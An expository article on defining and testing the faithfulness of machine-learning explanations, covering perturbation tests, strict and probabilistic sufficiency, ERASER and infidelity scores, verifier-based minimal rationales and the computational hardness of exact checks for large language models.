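# Defining the faithfulness of explanations when there are too many input perturbations to test

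## What a perturbation test of an explanation measures

Modern machine-learning models compute their outputs in so many arithmetic steps that nobody can tell from the steps why a model produced a particular output. Researchers therefore attach explanations to outputs, such as a list of the words that decided a classification or a paragraph in which a language model explains its own answer. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that its content is true of the model, whether or not people find it convincing. Researchers usually check faithfulness with a perturbation test. They change the input by deleting, masking or replacing words or by shifting numbers, run the model on the changed version (a *perturbation*), and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. For example, if the explanation for a positive classification of a film review is the word "great", removing that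 word should weaken the classification.

One such run takes little compute. But an explanation usually implies something about a whole *perturbation set*, meaning all the changed inputs that the claim covers, and deleting words from a 100-word text can produce more than 10³⁰ versions. A definition of faithfulness that requires testing every version cannot be applied as it stands to a large language model. The example below uses a model with sixteen possible inputs to show what the full test would establish if it could be finished.

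Explanations take several forms. A *rationale* names a subset of the input features as the basis of the output. An *attribution* gives each feature a number for its influence. A written self-explanation is prose that the model produces about its own answer. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's internal components that researchers propose as the source of some behaviour, and testing one requires intervening inside the network. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses the example review "This movie is great. I love it". A rationale for this review might be the pair "great" and "love", an attribution might give those two words high numbers and the rest low ones, and a self-explanation might be a sentence saying that both words express pleasure.

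### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the worrying example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

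An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody, while an explanation copied from what the audience would have said anyway is perfectly plausible but has no connection to the model.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as a report of what the model relied on. They conclude that a faithfulness test should not use human ratings of explanation quality, because a person able to judge would already understand the model. They also rule out using human-provided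 correct answers, because wrong predictions need faithful explanations too.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers had mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property and refuted one explanation method after another by counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will disagree with the model on some input. They proposed grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input space, down to single inputs, and left the formulas to others.

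The argument is good against explanations meant to summarise a model's reasoning in general, but it has less force against narrow claims. For example, the claim "These two features are enough to determine this output" can be exactly true, with nothing lost.

Researchers have since proposed many formulas but have not agreed on one. Lyu and colleagues still found no consistent formal definition in 2024. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

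### A classifier with sixteen inputs

Take a classifier that reads four binary features and outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or when $x_3$ is 1:

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3.$$

The function $f$ ignores $x_4$. The input to explain is $(1,1,0,1)$, on which $f$ outputs 1. Two candidate rationales are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. We test a rationale by holding its features at their actual values and trying every combination of values for the other two.

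| Values of the two free features | Rationale {1,2} ($x_3$, $x_4$ free) | Rationale {1,4} ($x_2$, $x_3$ free) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $f(1,1,0,0)=1$ | $f(1,0,0,1)=0$ |
| 0, 1 | $f(1,1,0,1)=1$ | $f(1,0,1,1)=1$ |
| 1, 0 | $f(1,1,1,0)=1$ | $f(1,1,0,1)=1$ |
| 1, 1 | $f(1,1,1,1)=1$ | $f(1,1,1,1)=1$ |

With $\{1,2\}$ fixed, the output stays at 1 in all four cases. That is *strict sufficiency*. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write it, for a rationale $R$ with $\bar R$ as the remaining features, as

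$$\forall z:\quad f(x_R; z_{\bar R}) = f(x),$$

where $(x_R; z_{\bar R})$ is the input that takes the features in $R$ from $x$ and the others from $z$.

With $\{1,4\}$ fixed, the output stays at 1 in three cases out of four, so the strict claim is false. A weaker one holds. Let $\mathcal D$ be a *perturbation distribution*, a rule for how likely each changed input is to come up. Then $R$ is *δ-sufficient* if

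$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_R=x_R\big)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

If inputs are drawn uniformly, $\{1,4\}$ is 0.75-sufficient. With δ = 1, δ-sufficiency is the same as strict sufficiency, provided $\mathcal D$ gives every permitted input a nonzero probability.

The value 0.75 depends on the distribution as much as on the model, so a δ reported without its distribution carries almost no information. The rationale fails only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0. If each free feature is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the same rationale for the same output is 0.99-sufficient; if that probability is 0.1, it is 0.19-sufficient.

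Probabilistic sufficiency is also odd in that adding features to a δ-sufficient rationale can make it insufficient, which never happens under strict sufficiency. With only $x_1$ fixed, the output stays at 1 with probability 0.75. Fixing $x_3 = 0$ as well lowers the probability to 0.5, because $x_3$ can no longer switch to 1 and keep the output at 1. Fixing $x_2$ too raises it to 1. Bassan and colleagues show that this lack of monotonicity is a general feature of the definition for single inputs. Both versions of sufficiency also allow useless features into the rationale (here $\{1\}$ and $\{1,4\}$ both score 0.75), which is one reason researchers look for small rationales.

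A *contrastive reason* answers the opposite question, which features could overturn the output:

$$\exists z:\quad f(z_R; x_{\bar R}) \neq f(x).$$

Changing $x_1$ alone gives $f(0,1,0,1)=0$, so $\{1\}$ is a contrastive reason, and so is $\{2\}$. Changing $x_4$ alone does nothing. Comparing the two formulas shows that $R$ is a contrastive reason exactly when the features outside $R$ are not strictly sufficient. One run that flips the output thus proves a contrastive claim and refutes a strict one, whereas proving the strict claim takes the whole perturbation set, or a proof that covers it. (For small neural networks, programs called verifiers can supply such proofs.)

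Then there are averages. Bassan and colleagues define a global version of δ-sufficiency, in which one set of features has to serve for all inputs and the agreement probability is averaged over them:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_R=x_R\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

For the toy classifier under uniform draws, fixing the set $\{3\}$ preserves the output with probability 0.8125 on average over inputs, the highest of any single feature. On the input $(1,1,0,1)$, however, the probability is only 0.25. The set $\{1,2\}$ averages 0.625, but fixing it always preserves the output on that input.

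"For every perturbation", "with probability δ" and "on average" support different conclusions. If a claim about every perturbation is true, there are no exceptions. A claim with probability δ allows exceptions but limits their share for the input in question, under the stated distribution. An average over inputs guarantees nothing about any particular input. Much of the confusion about faithfulness in large models comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

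### Scores in place of verdicts

Most experiments on language models use none of the definitions above. They use scores that need only a few runs. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score for the class it originally predicted, usually a probability. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales marked by people, defined two such scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

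$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A high comprehensiveness score means deleting the rationale substantially lowered the model's probability for its original prediction. Sufficiency is low when the rationale alone nearly preserves that probability. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues use its top-ranked words as the rationale. They either take as many words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or average the scores over several cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50%.

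Each score for a given rationale rests on a single comparison. In the toy classifier, if $s$ is the output itself and "deleted" means "set to 0", the rationale $\{1,2\}$ gets the best possible scores, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. The rationale $\{1,4\}$ also gets 1 for comprehensiveness, but it gets 1 for sufficiency, the worst possible score, because the only completion tested is the one in four that fails. If "deleted" instead means "set to 1", every rationale passes the sufficiency test, including $\{4\}$, a feature that the classifier ignores. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call this kind of claim baseline sufficiency and warn that it depends heavily on the baseline chosen. With text, the choice is between deletion, a mask symbol and some substitute word, and each may produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data.

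For attributions the corresponding measure is *infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let $I$ be a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, with distribution $\mu$, and let $\phi$ be the vector of attributions. Then

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb E_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

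The first term is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the second is the change that occurs. Infidelity is therefore a mean squared prediction error, and zero is perfect. It is again an average, this time over perturbations of one input, so it can be low even when a few predictions are far off.

Infidelity depends on the distribution of perturbations at least as much as δ did. Suppose the tester flips one feature of $(1,1,0,1)$ at a time, each equally often. Flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ reduces the output to 0, and flipping $x_3$ or $x_4$ changes nothing, so the attribution $(1,1,0,0)$ predicts every change and has infidelity 0. If the tester instead redraws all four features uniformly, the same attribution has infidelity 0.875. The attribution with the lowest infidelity, 0.1125, is then $(0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.2)$, which assigns weight to $x_4$ even though $x_4$ never affects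 the output. This happens because the formula has no constant term, so a feature that often changes absorbs part of the average drop in score. Minimizing infidelity therefore does not guarantee that each number in the attribution correctly describes its feature.

Yeh and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength because it connects methods that had looked unrelated. They prove that several popular attributions each minimise infidelity for their own perturbation distribution. These include the gradient and, after rescaling by the input, Shapley values, which divide a total among its contributors by a rule from game theory. The choice of distribution therefore largely determines which method scores best.

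Perturbation scores are still informative, because they can rank explanation methods differently from a test of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed inputs, and attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that are often displayed as explanations. LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but a plausibility test would have favored attention weights on five of them, where they agreed better with the words that people had marked. The comprehensiveness test does somewhat favor LIME, though, because LIME is itself built from perturbations. Lyu and colleagues object more generally that a perturbation score in effect treats one explanation method as the ground truth for the others.

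### What the tester has to choose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break perturbation tests into three choices. The first is the set of comparison inputs and the probability of each. The second is the assessment, a rule for which model responses count as favourable, which expresses what the tester takes the explanation to claim. The third is the aggregation, the way of combining the results into one number. Shanklin et al. rewrite eight published criteria in this form. In comprehensiveness, the comparison is the input without the rationale, and the favourable response is a large drop. In infidelity, the comparisons are random changes to the input, the favourable response is a drop close to the predicted one, and the aggregation is a mean.

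The definitions from the toy example fit the same scheme. Each comparison scores 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes. Strict sufficiency takes the minimum score over the perturbation set, while δ-sufficiency takes the mean and compares it with a threshold. The difference between "every" and "with probability δ" is therefore only in how the scores are aggregated, and choosing the comparison inputs more carefully would not remove it.

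The choice of test can reverse a ranking of explanations. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four binary features whose score on the input $(1,1,1,1)$ is 20, and they compare three attributions of that score using three criteria. Infidelity uses single-feature changes, and the other two criteria use the top two features as the rationale.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
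|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution comes first on one criterion, and any two of the criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. This happens even though the model is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score. The reversal between sufficiency and comprehensiveness arises because keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves the same input as deleting features 3 and 4. The same drop of 19 in the table therefore counts against the first attribution under sufficiency and in favour of the third under comprehensiveness.

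More data would not resolve this, because each criterion computes its own quantity exactly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation means. A rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on the features it highlights or that those features are enough for the prediction, and the rationale itself does not show which.

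Their example from consumer credit shows how the choice can affect applicants. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection. Suppose a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-type attribution assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The notice is accurate about shares of responsibility but misleading about what would help most, and which of these it should get right depends on the law and its purposes.

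### Behaviour and mechanism

All the criteria in this scheme depend only on the model's outputs for the original and changed inputs, so they cannot distinguish between mechanisms that give the same outputs. The toy classifier computes $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$. A second program could compute $(x_1 \vee x_3) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$, and a third could look the answer up in a table with sixteen rows. All three give the same output on every input, so any given rationale or attribution gets the same result for each program, even when the tester runs the complete perturbation set.

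How much this matters depends on how one defines a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, an assumption underlying much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject it with a persuasive counterexample. Different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by entirely different procedures, and it would be strange to demand one explanation for all of them.

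If a rationale is read as "these features are enough", a completed test settles whether it is true, because the claim is only about behaviour. A written self-explanation often makes claims about more than behaviour. Suppose a model's explanation is that it first checked $x_3$ and only then looked at the other two features. That explanation could be false even if the model's outputs on all sixteen inputs are exactly what it implies.

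## Exact checking in small models

The surest way to check a claim about every perturbation is to run the model on all of them. Twenty features that can each be on or off give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ inputs, which a model that takes a millisecond per run can process in about 17 minutes. If the tester stores the outputs in a table, they can use it to check many claims. For a rationale of five features, they look up the 32,768 rows that match the input on those five and check whether all have the same output. But each extra feature doubles the table, and with 40 features the same model would need about 35 years.

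*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) enumerates all 124,416 possible inputs of a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool the agent calls and the domain it contacts. The program blocks a request if any of eight rules matches it, and allows it otherwise. The paper computes every *minimal* rationale for every decision, meaning a strictly sufficient rationale that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Blocked requests have minimal rationales of two or three features, because one matching rule is enough to block. Allowed requests need three to six, because the rationale has to rule out all eight rules. Of all the requests, 52% have more than one minimal rationale.

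A complete answer key like this can be used to grade methods that don't test every input. One such method, which changes each feature on its own and names the ones whose change flips the decision, found a minimal rationale in only 52% of test cases. It fails, for example, on the toy classifier $f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ with input $(1,1,1,1)$. Either $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ or $x_3 = 1$ is enough for the output 1, so no single change flips it and the method names nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that could run the program on altered requests and check candidate rationales, found a minimal one in 58% of 120 cases. With an added one-sentence instruction to drop any feature the decision did not need, it reached 75%.

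### Replacing cases with regions

Enumeration fails when features are continuous, because a pixel's brightness can take any value in a range. Testing a fine grid of values doesn't settle the claim either, since the output could change between two grid points. A verifier avoids the problem by reasoning about a whole region of inputs at once. For neural networks the region is usually a small box around the input, in which each free feature can move by at most a radius $\varepsilon$. Strict sufficiency then becomes

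$$\forall z \ \text{with}\ \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon:\quad f(x_R; z_{\bar R}) = f(x),$$

where $f$ is the predicted class.

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes an unwanted output. It determines whether any input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025, *Explaining, Fast and Slow*). For a rationale, the input condition holds the rationale's features at their actual values and lets the others vary within the radius. An output is unwanted if some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If no input produces such an output, the rationale is strictly sufficient within the radius. Any input that does is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it once.

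The simplest way to prove that no counterexample exists is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three input features, three hidden neurons and two output classes. On the input $(0,1,1)$, class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. The candidate rationale is $\{2,3\}$, which leaves feature 1 free to take any value from 0 to 1.

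The first hidden neuron computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$. With $x_2 = x_3 = 1$, this is 3 when $x_1 = 0$ and 5 when $x_1 = 1$, so the neuron's interval is $[3,5]$. The same calculation gives $[3,5]$ for the second neuron and $[6,7]$ for the third. (The neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative values with 0, but nothing here is negative.) Class 1's score is twice the first neuron plus the other two, so its bounds are

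$$2\cdot 3 + 3 + 6 = 15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\cdot 5 + 5 + 7 = 22.$$

The interval for class 2 is $[46,55]$. Its lower end is well above the highest possible score for class 1, so a few sums are enough to show that none of the infinitely many permitted values of feature 1 can change the prediction.

The intervals always contain the true scores, so a proof based on them is valid, but they can be too wide to prove something true. For example, if all three features of the same network vary between 0 and 1, the intervals are $[0,22]$ for class 1 and $[10,55]$ for class 2. They overlap, so the check is inconclusive. But according to weights worked out from the published intervals, class 2 leads by 10 on $(0,0,0)$, and its lead grows as any feature rises. The network therefore predicts class 2 on every permitted input, and the empty rationale is strictly sufficient. The intervals still overlap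 because they bound each score separately. Class 1 reaches 22 only on $(1,1,1)$, where class 2 scores 55, and class 2 falls to 10 only on $(0,0,0)$, where class 1 scores 0.

Stronger verifiers bound the predicted class's lead directly and split the problem when the bound is too loose. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the standard procedure, branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the lead over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it picks a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative and treats the two cases as separate problems. Within each problem that ReLU is linear, so the bounds get tighter. Given unlimited time, this always ends in a proof or a counterexample. But the number of problems can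 double with each round of splitting, so practical verifiers have a time limit and return "undecided" if they reach it.

### Finding a minimal rationale

When no rationale is given, the usual algorithm for finding one starts with all the features, which are trivially sufficient, and goes through them one at a time. It uses the verifier to check whether the remaining set would still be sufficient without each feature. If so, it drops the feature permanently. Otherwise, it keeps it.

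On the toy classifier with input $(1,1,0,1)$, the run goes like this:

| Feature under test | Features still fixed | Sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | No, $f(0,1,0,1)=0$ | Keep 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | No, $f(1,0,0,1)=0$ | Keep 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | Yes | Drop 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Yes | Drop 4 |

The algorithm returns $\{1,2\}$ after one check per feature. A single pass is enough because dropping features only enlarges the set of inputs that the claim covers. The counterexample that made the algorithm keep feature 1 is still a counterexample after it drops features 3 and 4. This argument fails for δ-sufficiency, where dropping a feature can raise the probability.

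A minimal rationale need not be the smallest one. On $(1,1,1,1)$ the toy classifier has two minimal rationales, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. Testing the features in numerical order gives $\{3\}$, while testing feature 3 first gives $\{1,2\}$. The order also matters in real networks. When Bassan and colleagues tried different orders on a classifier of handwritten digits, rationales averaged 153 pixels if the algorithm started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 if it went through the image in sequence. So the prediction may still have depended on a pixel that is missing from one minimal rationale.

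Checking every feature separately and then dropping all the ones that pass would be faster but unsound, because two features can each be dispensable alone but not together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. On $(1,1,1,1)$ the output survives any change to feature 1 alone and any change to feature 3 alone, but setting both to 0 flips it. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this problem by using a verifier that returns numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. It produces a linear upper bound on how far each rival class is ahead, which gives the most that each free feature could add to the rival's position. If the rival is still not ahead after all these contributions are added, all of those features can be dropped together. In the three-feature network, class 1 starts 31 points behind. Freeing feature 1 cannot help it, and freeing features 2 and 3 together can add at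 most 21 points, so all three features can be dropped in one step.

When the verifier has a time limit, the rationale may not be minimal. If the verifier returns "undecided", the algorithm keeps the feature, so the final rationale is still provably sufficient but may contain features that were not shown to be necessary. De Palma and colleagues found an extreme case with a three-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits and a limit of 60 seconds per call. The rationales averaged 248 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of them.

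To fix this, they let the undecided pixels vary as well during later checks, so the search for counterexamples covers more inputs. The average rationale grew slightly, to 255 pixels, but 160 of them now had a counterexample, and the mean time per image fell from 45 minutes to 10. This result is weaker than true minimality, because each counterexample may also depend on changes to undecided pixels. It still separates the pixels that can help to flip the prediction from those the verifier could not decide.

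### Proving the claim on a smaller network

The greedy algorithm calls the verifier once per feature, and each call gets slower as the network grows. Bassan and colleagues speed this up by running most of the calls on a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons that behave similarly in the region of interest. The merged network outputs a range for each class instead of a number, and the construction guarantees that the range contains the original network's score for every permitted input.

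A rationale proved on the merged network therefore holds for the original. If the bottom of the predicted class's range is above the top of every other range when the rationale's features are fixed, the predicted class also wins in the original network, because the original scores lie inside those ranges. If the ranges overlap, the predicted class might still win in the original network.

In the three-feature network, merging all three hidden neurons gives one neuron with the interval $[3,7]$ when features 2 and 3 are fixed. Class 1's range widens to $[12,28]$ and class 2's to $[31,59]$. They don't overlap, so the merged network is good enough to prove $\{2,3\}$. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges become $[4,28]$ and $[17,59]$, which settles nothing. Merging only the first two neurons gives $[8,22]$ and $[37,55]$, and that proves $\{3\}$. (This version of merging simply adds up the outgoing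 weights, which works here because they are all positive. With weights of 1 and −1 the sum would be 0 and would hide a real effect. The actual method removes the merged neurons and adds the full range of their possible contributions to the next layer.)

The full algorithm automates these steps. For each feature, it first tries to prove on a merged network that the rationale can omit the feature. If that fails, it takes a counterexample from the merged network and runs it on the original. If the original network's prediction changes, the feature stays in the rationale. Otherwise, the counterexample is an artifact of the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the experiments, it starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time, up to the original network if necessary. When run to the end, it returns the same rationale as the ordinary greedy algorithm.

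Bassan and colleagues tested this with one network for each of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and the other two were small convolutional networks. For comparison, they ran Anchors, which estimates from random samples how often the output stays the same, and SIS (sufficient input subsets). Both methods look for sufficient rationales without proving that they are sufficient. The table gives averages over 100 images per dataset, with the share of rationales that were strictly sufficient and the time per image.

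| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Greedy algorithm, original network | 100%, 207.80 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Greedy algorithm, merging and splitting | 100%, 121.95 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Merging cut the time by 41%, 36% and 56%, but a single traffic sign still took almost three hours, compared with a fraction of a second for Anchors. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the merging version reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the ordinary algorithm. Both sets are provably sufficient, but the smaller one is more informative about the prediction.

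A user who assumes that the pixels in an Anchors rationale guarantee the prediction would be wrong for most of these images. However, Anchors is designed only to find rationales that are δ-sufficient under its own perturbation distribution. A rationale can meet that standard and still fail the strict test, so the 25% is not an accuracy rate for Anchors.

### What the proof covers

A proof of sufficiency holds only within the declared radius. For MNIST and GTSRB, Bassan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that lets each free pixel shift by about two and a half of the 255 grey levels, too little for most people to notice. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.001, because the network was not very robust. These proofs don't cover larger changes, such as blacking out a pixel or covering part of a sign.

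The rationale also depends on the radius. In a separate MNIST experiment that used the same networks and method throughout, the average rationale had 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee but requires more pixels to stay fixed. If the radius is so small that no permitted change flips the prediction, the empty rationale is strictly sufficient, even though the network used some of the pixels.

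This makes it risky to read such a rationale as a list of what the network relied on. It is closer to a list of pixels that must stay fixed to protect the prediction against small, worst-case changes. Bassan and colleagues sometimes claim more than this. For one traffic sign, the rationale includes the edges but not the interior, and they conclude that the interior pixels are irrelevant, though the proof supports this only for shifts of up to 0.01. They also report that 93% of the pixels in their traffic-sign rationales fell inside the area that human annotators had marked as the sign, against 60% for Anchors, which is evidence that the rationales are plausible but not that they are faithful.

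### Small text classifiers

Words are discrete, but a neural network receives each word as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so a verifier can work with a region of embeddings just as it does with a region of pixel values. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* to compute exact rationales for small networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. They tested 40 texts of up to 100 words.

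La Malfa and colleagues considered two kinds of region. One lets a word's embedding move by up to a fixed distance, like the radius for pixels. The other lets it move anywhere in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word's $k$ nearest neighbours, which covers replacing the word with any of them. They mostly used the box, partly because a number of neighbours is easier to interpret than a distance. They avoided unlimited changes because the only sufficient rationale would then usually be the whole text. This happened even with a fixed distance of 0.1 for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings".

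Their method finds the smallest rationale, not merely a minimal one. Each counterexample changes certain words, and any sufficient rationale must contain at least one of them, or the same counterexample would refute it. The algorithm therefore proposes the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every counterexample found so far, and the verifier checks it. If the verifier finds a new counterexample, the algorithm adds it and proposes again. On the toy classifier with input $(1,1,0,1)$, the algorithm would start with the empty set and might get a counterexample that changes only $x_1$. It would then propose $\{1\}$, get a counterexample that changes only $x_2$, and propose $\{1,2\}$, which the verifier would prove sufficient. Any smaller set would leave out $x_1$ or $x_2$, so one of the two counterexamples would refute it.

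The same method can test for bias. La Malfa and colleagues checked whether a prediction depends on proper names by looking for a sufficient rationale that contained none. If there isn't one, changing only the names, within the permitted boxes, can flip the prediction. They found two film reviews with no such rationale, one of which opens by naming the actress Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor.

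They also checked Anchors rationales against the boxes, and the two kinds of claim differ even more than they do with images. In Anchors, *precision* means the probability in δ-sufficiency.

| Network and dataset | Average precision of Anchors | Share strictly sufficient within the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
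| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors isn't meant to give a strict guarantee, and they suggest using their method to add the fewest words needed for one. The low percentages may also overstate how fragile these rationales are for real sentences, because a box contains many points that are not the embedding of any word. A proof over the box is valid for every replacement word inside it, but a counterexample may be an input that no text can produce, so a failure doesn't show that any actual replacement would flip the prediction.

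*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies exact sufficient and contrastive explanations to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Bassan and colleagues' tests on neural networks included safeNLP, a medical-safety dataset and the only language task in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The greedy algorithm took 0.71 seconds per input on the original network and 0.66 seconds with merging. Both times are short, and merging saves little, because the network has few nonlinear neurons. The rationales had an average size of 6.67 in both versions. The perturbations shift an embedding of the input, so this size probably counts embedding coordinates, not words, which would make the rationales hard for a person to read.

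## Why exact checking breaks down for large language models

The neural networks in the previous section were tiny by current standards. The largest digit classifier had about 400,000 weights, while a large language model has billions. Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Exact checking fails for these models partly because a prompt has so many perturbations, and partly because no known method can quickly prove or disprove claims about all of them for every network. The internal design of language models also makes proofs harder.

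### The number of perturbations

If a tester may delete any combination of tokens from a 100-token prompt, there are $2^{100}$ versions to run (about $1.3\times10^{30}$). At a million runs per second, this would take around $4\times10^{16}$ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Faster hardware doesn't help much, because each extra token doubles the work. In a year, a machine doing a million runs per second could test every version of a prompt of up to 44 tokens, and a machine a million times faster could test prompts of up to 64.

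Replacing tokens creates more perturbations to test than deleting them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten given positions can hold $50{,}000^{10}$ different sequences, about $10^{47}$. If the tester can also choose which ten of the 100 positions to change, the number rises to about $10^{60}$.

Some restricted claims can still be checked exactly. Deleting at most three tokens from a 100-token prompt gives 166,751 versions, and replacing any single token gives about five million, so a tester could run them all. Replacing any two tokens, however, gives $1.2\times10^{13}$ versions, which would take 143 days at a million runs per second. Treating whole phrases as single units reduces the number, but rationales usually imply claims about changes to far more than two tokens. If ten words out of 100 are strictly sufficient, no combination of changes to the other 90 can alter the output.

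The number of perturbations alone doesn't rule out an exact check, though. In the three-feature network of the previous section, a few sums covered infinitely many values of feature 1. The remaining question is whether every network has a similar shortcut.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^3$, as opposed to $2^n$. Three classes of harder problems matter here:

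- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as finding values that make a logical formula true.
- Σ₂ᴾ contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible reply, such as whether some small rationale survives every perturbation.
- NPᴾᴾ contains search problems in which checking a single candidate can require deciding whether most of an exponentially large set of cases meet a condition.

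A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem, and that the other two classes contain even harder problems, but nobody has proved either.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) places the search for the smallest sufficient rationale of a ReLU network in these classes. The class depends on what happens to the features outside the rationale.

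| Values of the other features | Checking one rationale | Finding the smallest rationale | Approximation that is still hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | One run | NP-complete | Within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
| Every value within a radius | Search for a counterexample | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Within a factor of $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ |
| Random draws from a distribution | Estimate or count how often the output survives | NPᴾᴾ-hard | Within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |

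In the baseline row, each check is trivial, but the search is still hard because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. In the strict case, each check is also hard. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues point out that it amounts to a verification query, a problem that earlier work proved NP-complete.

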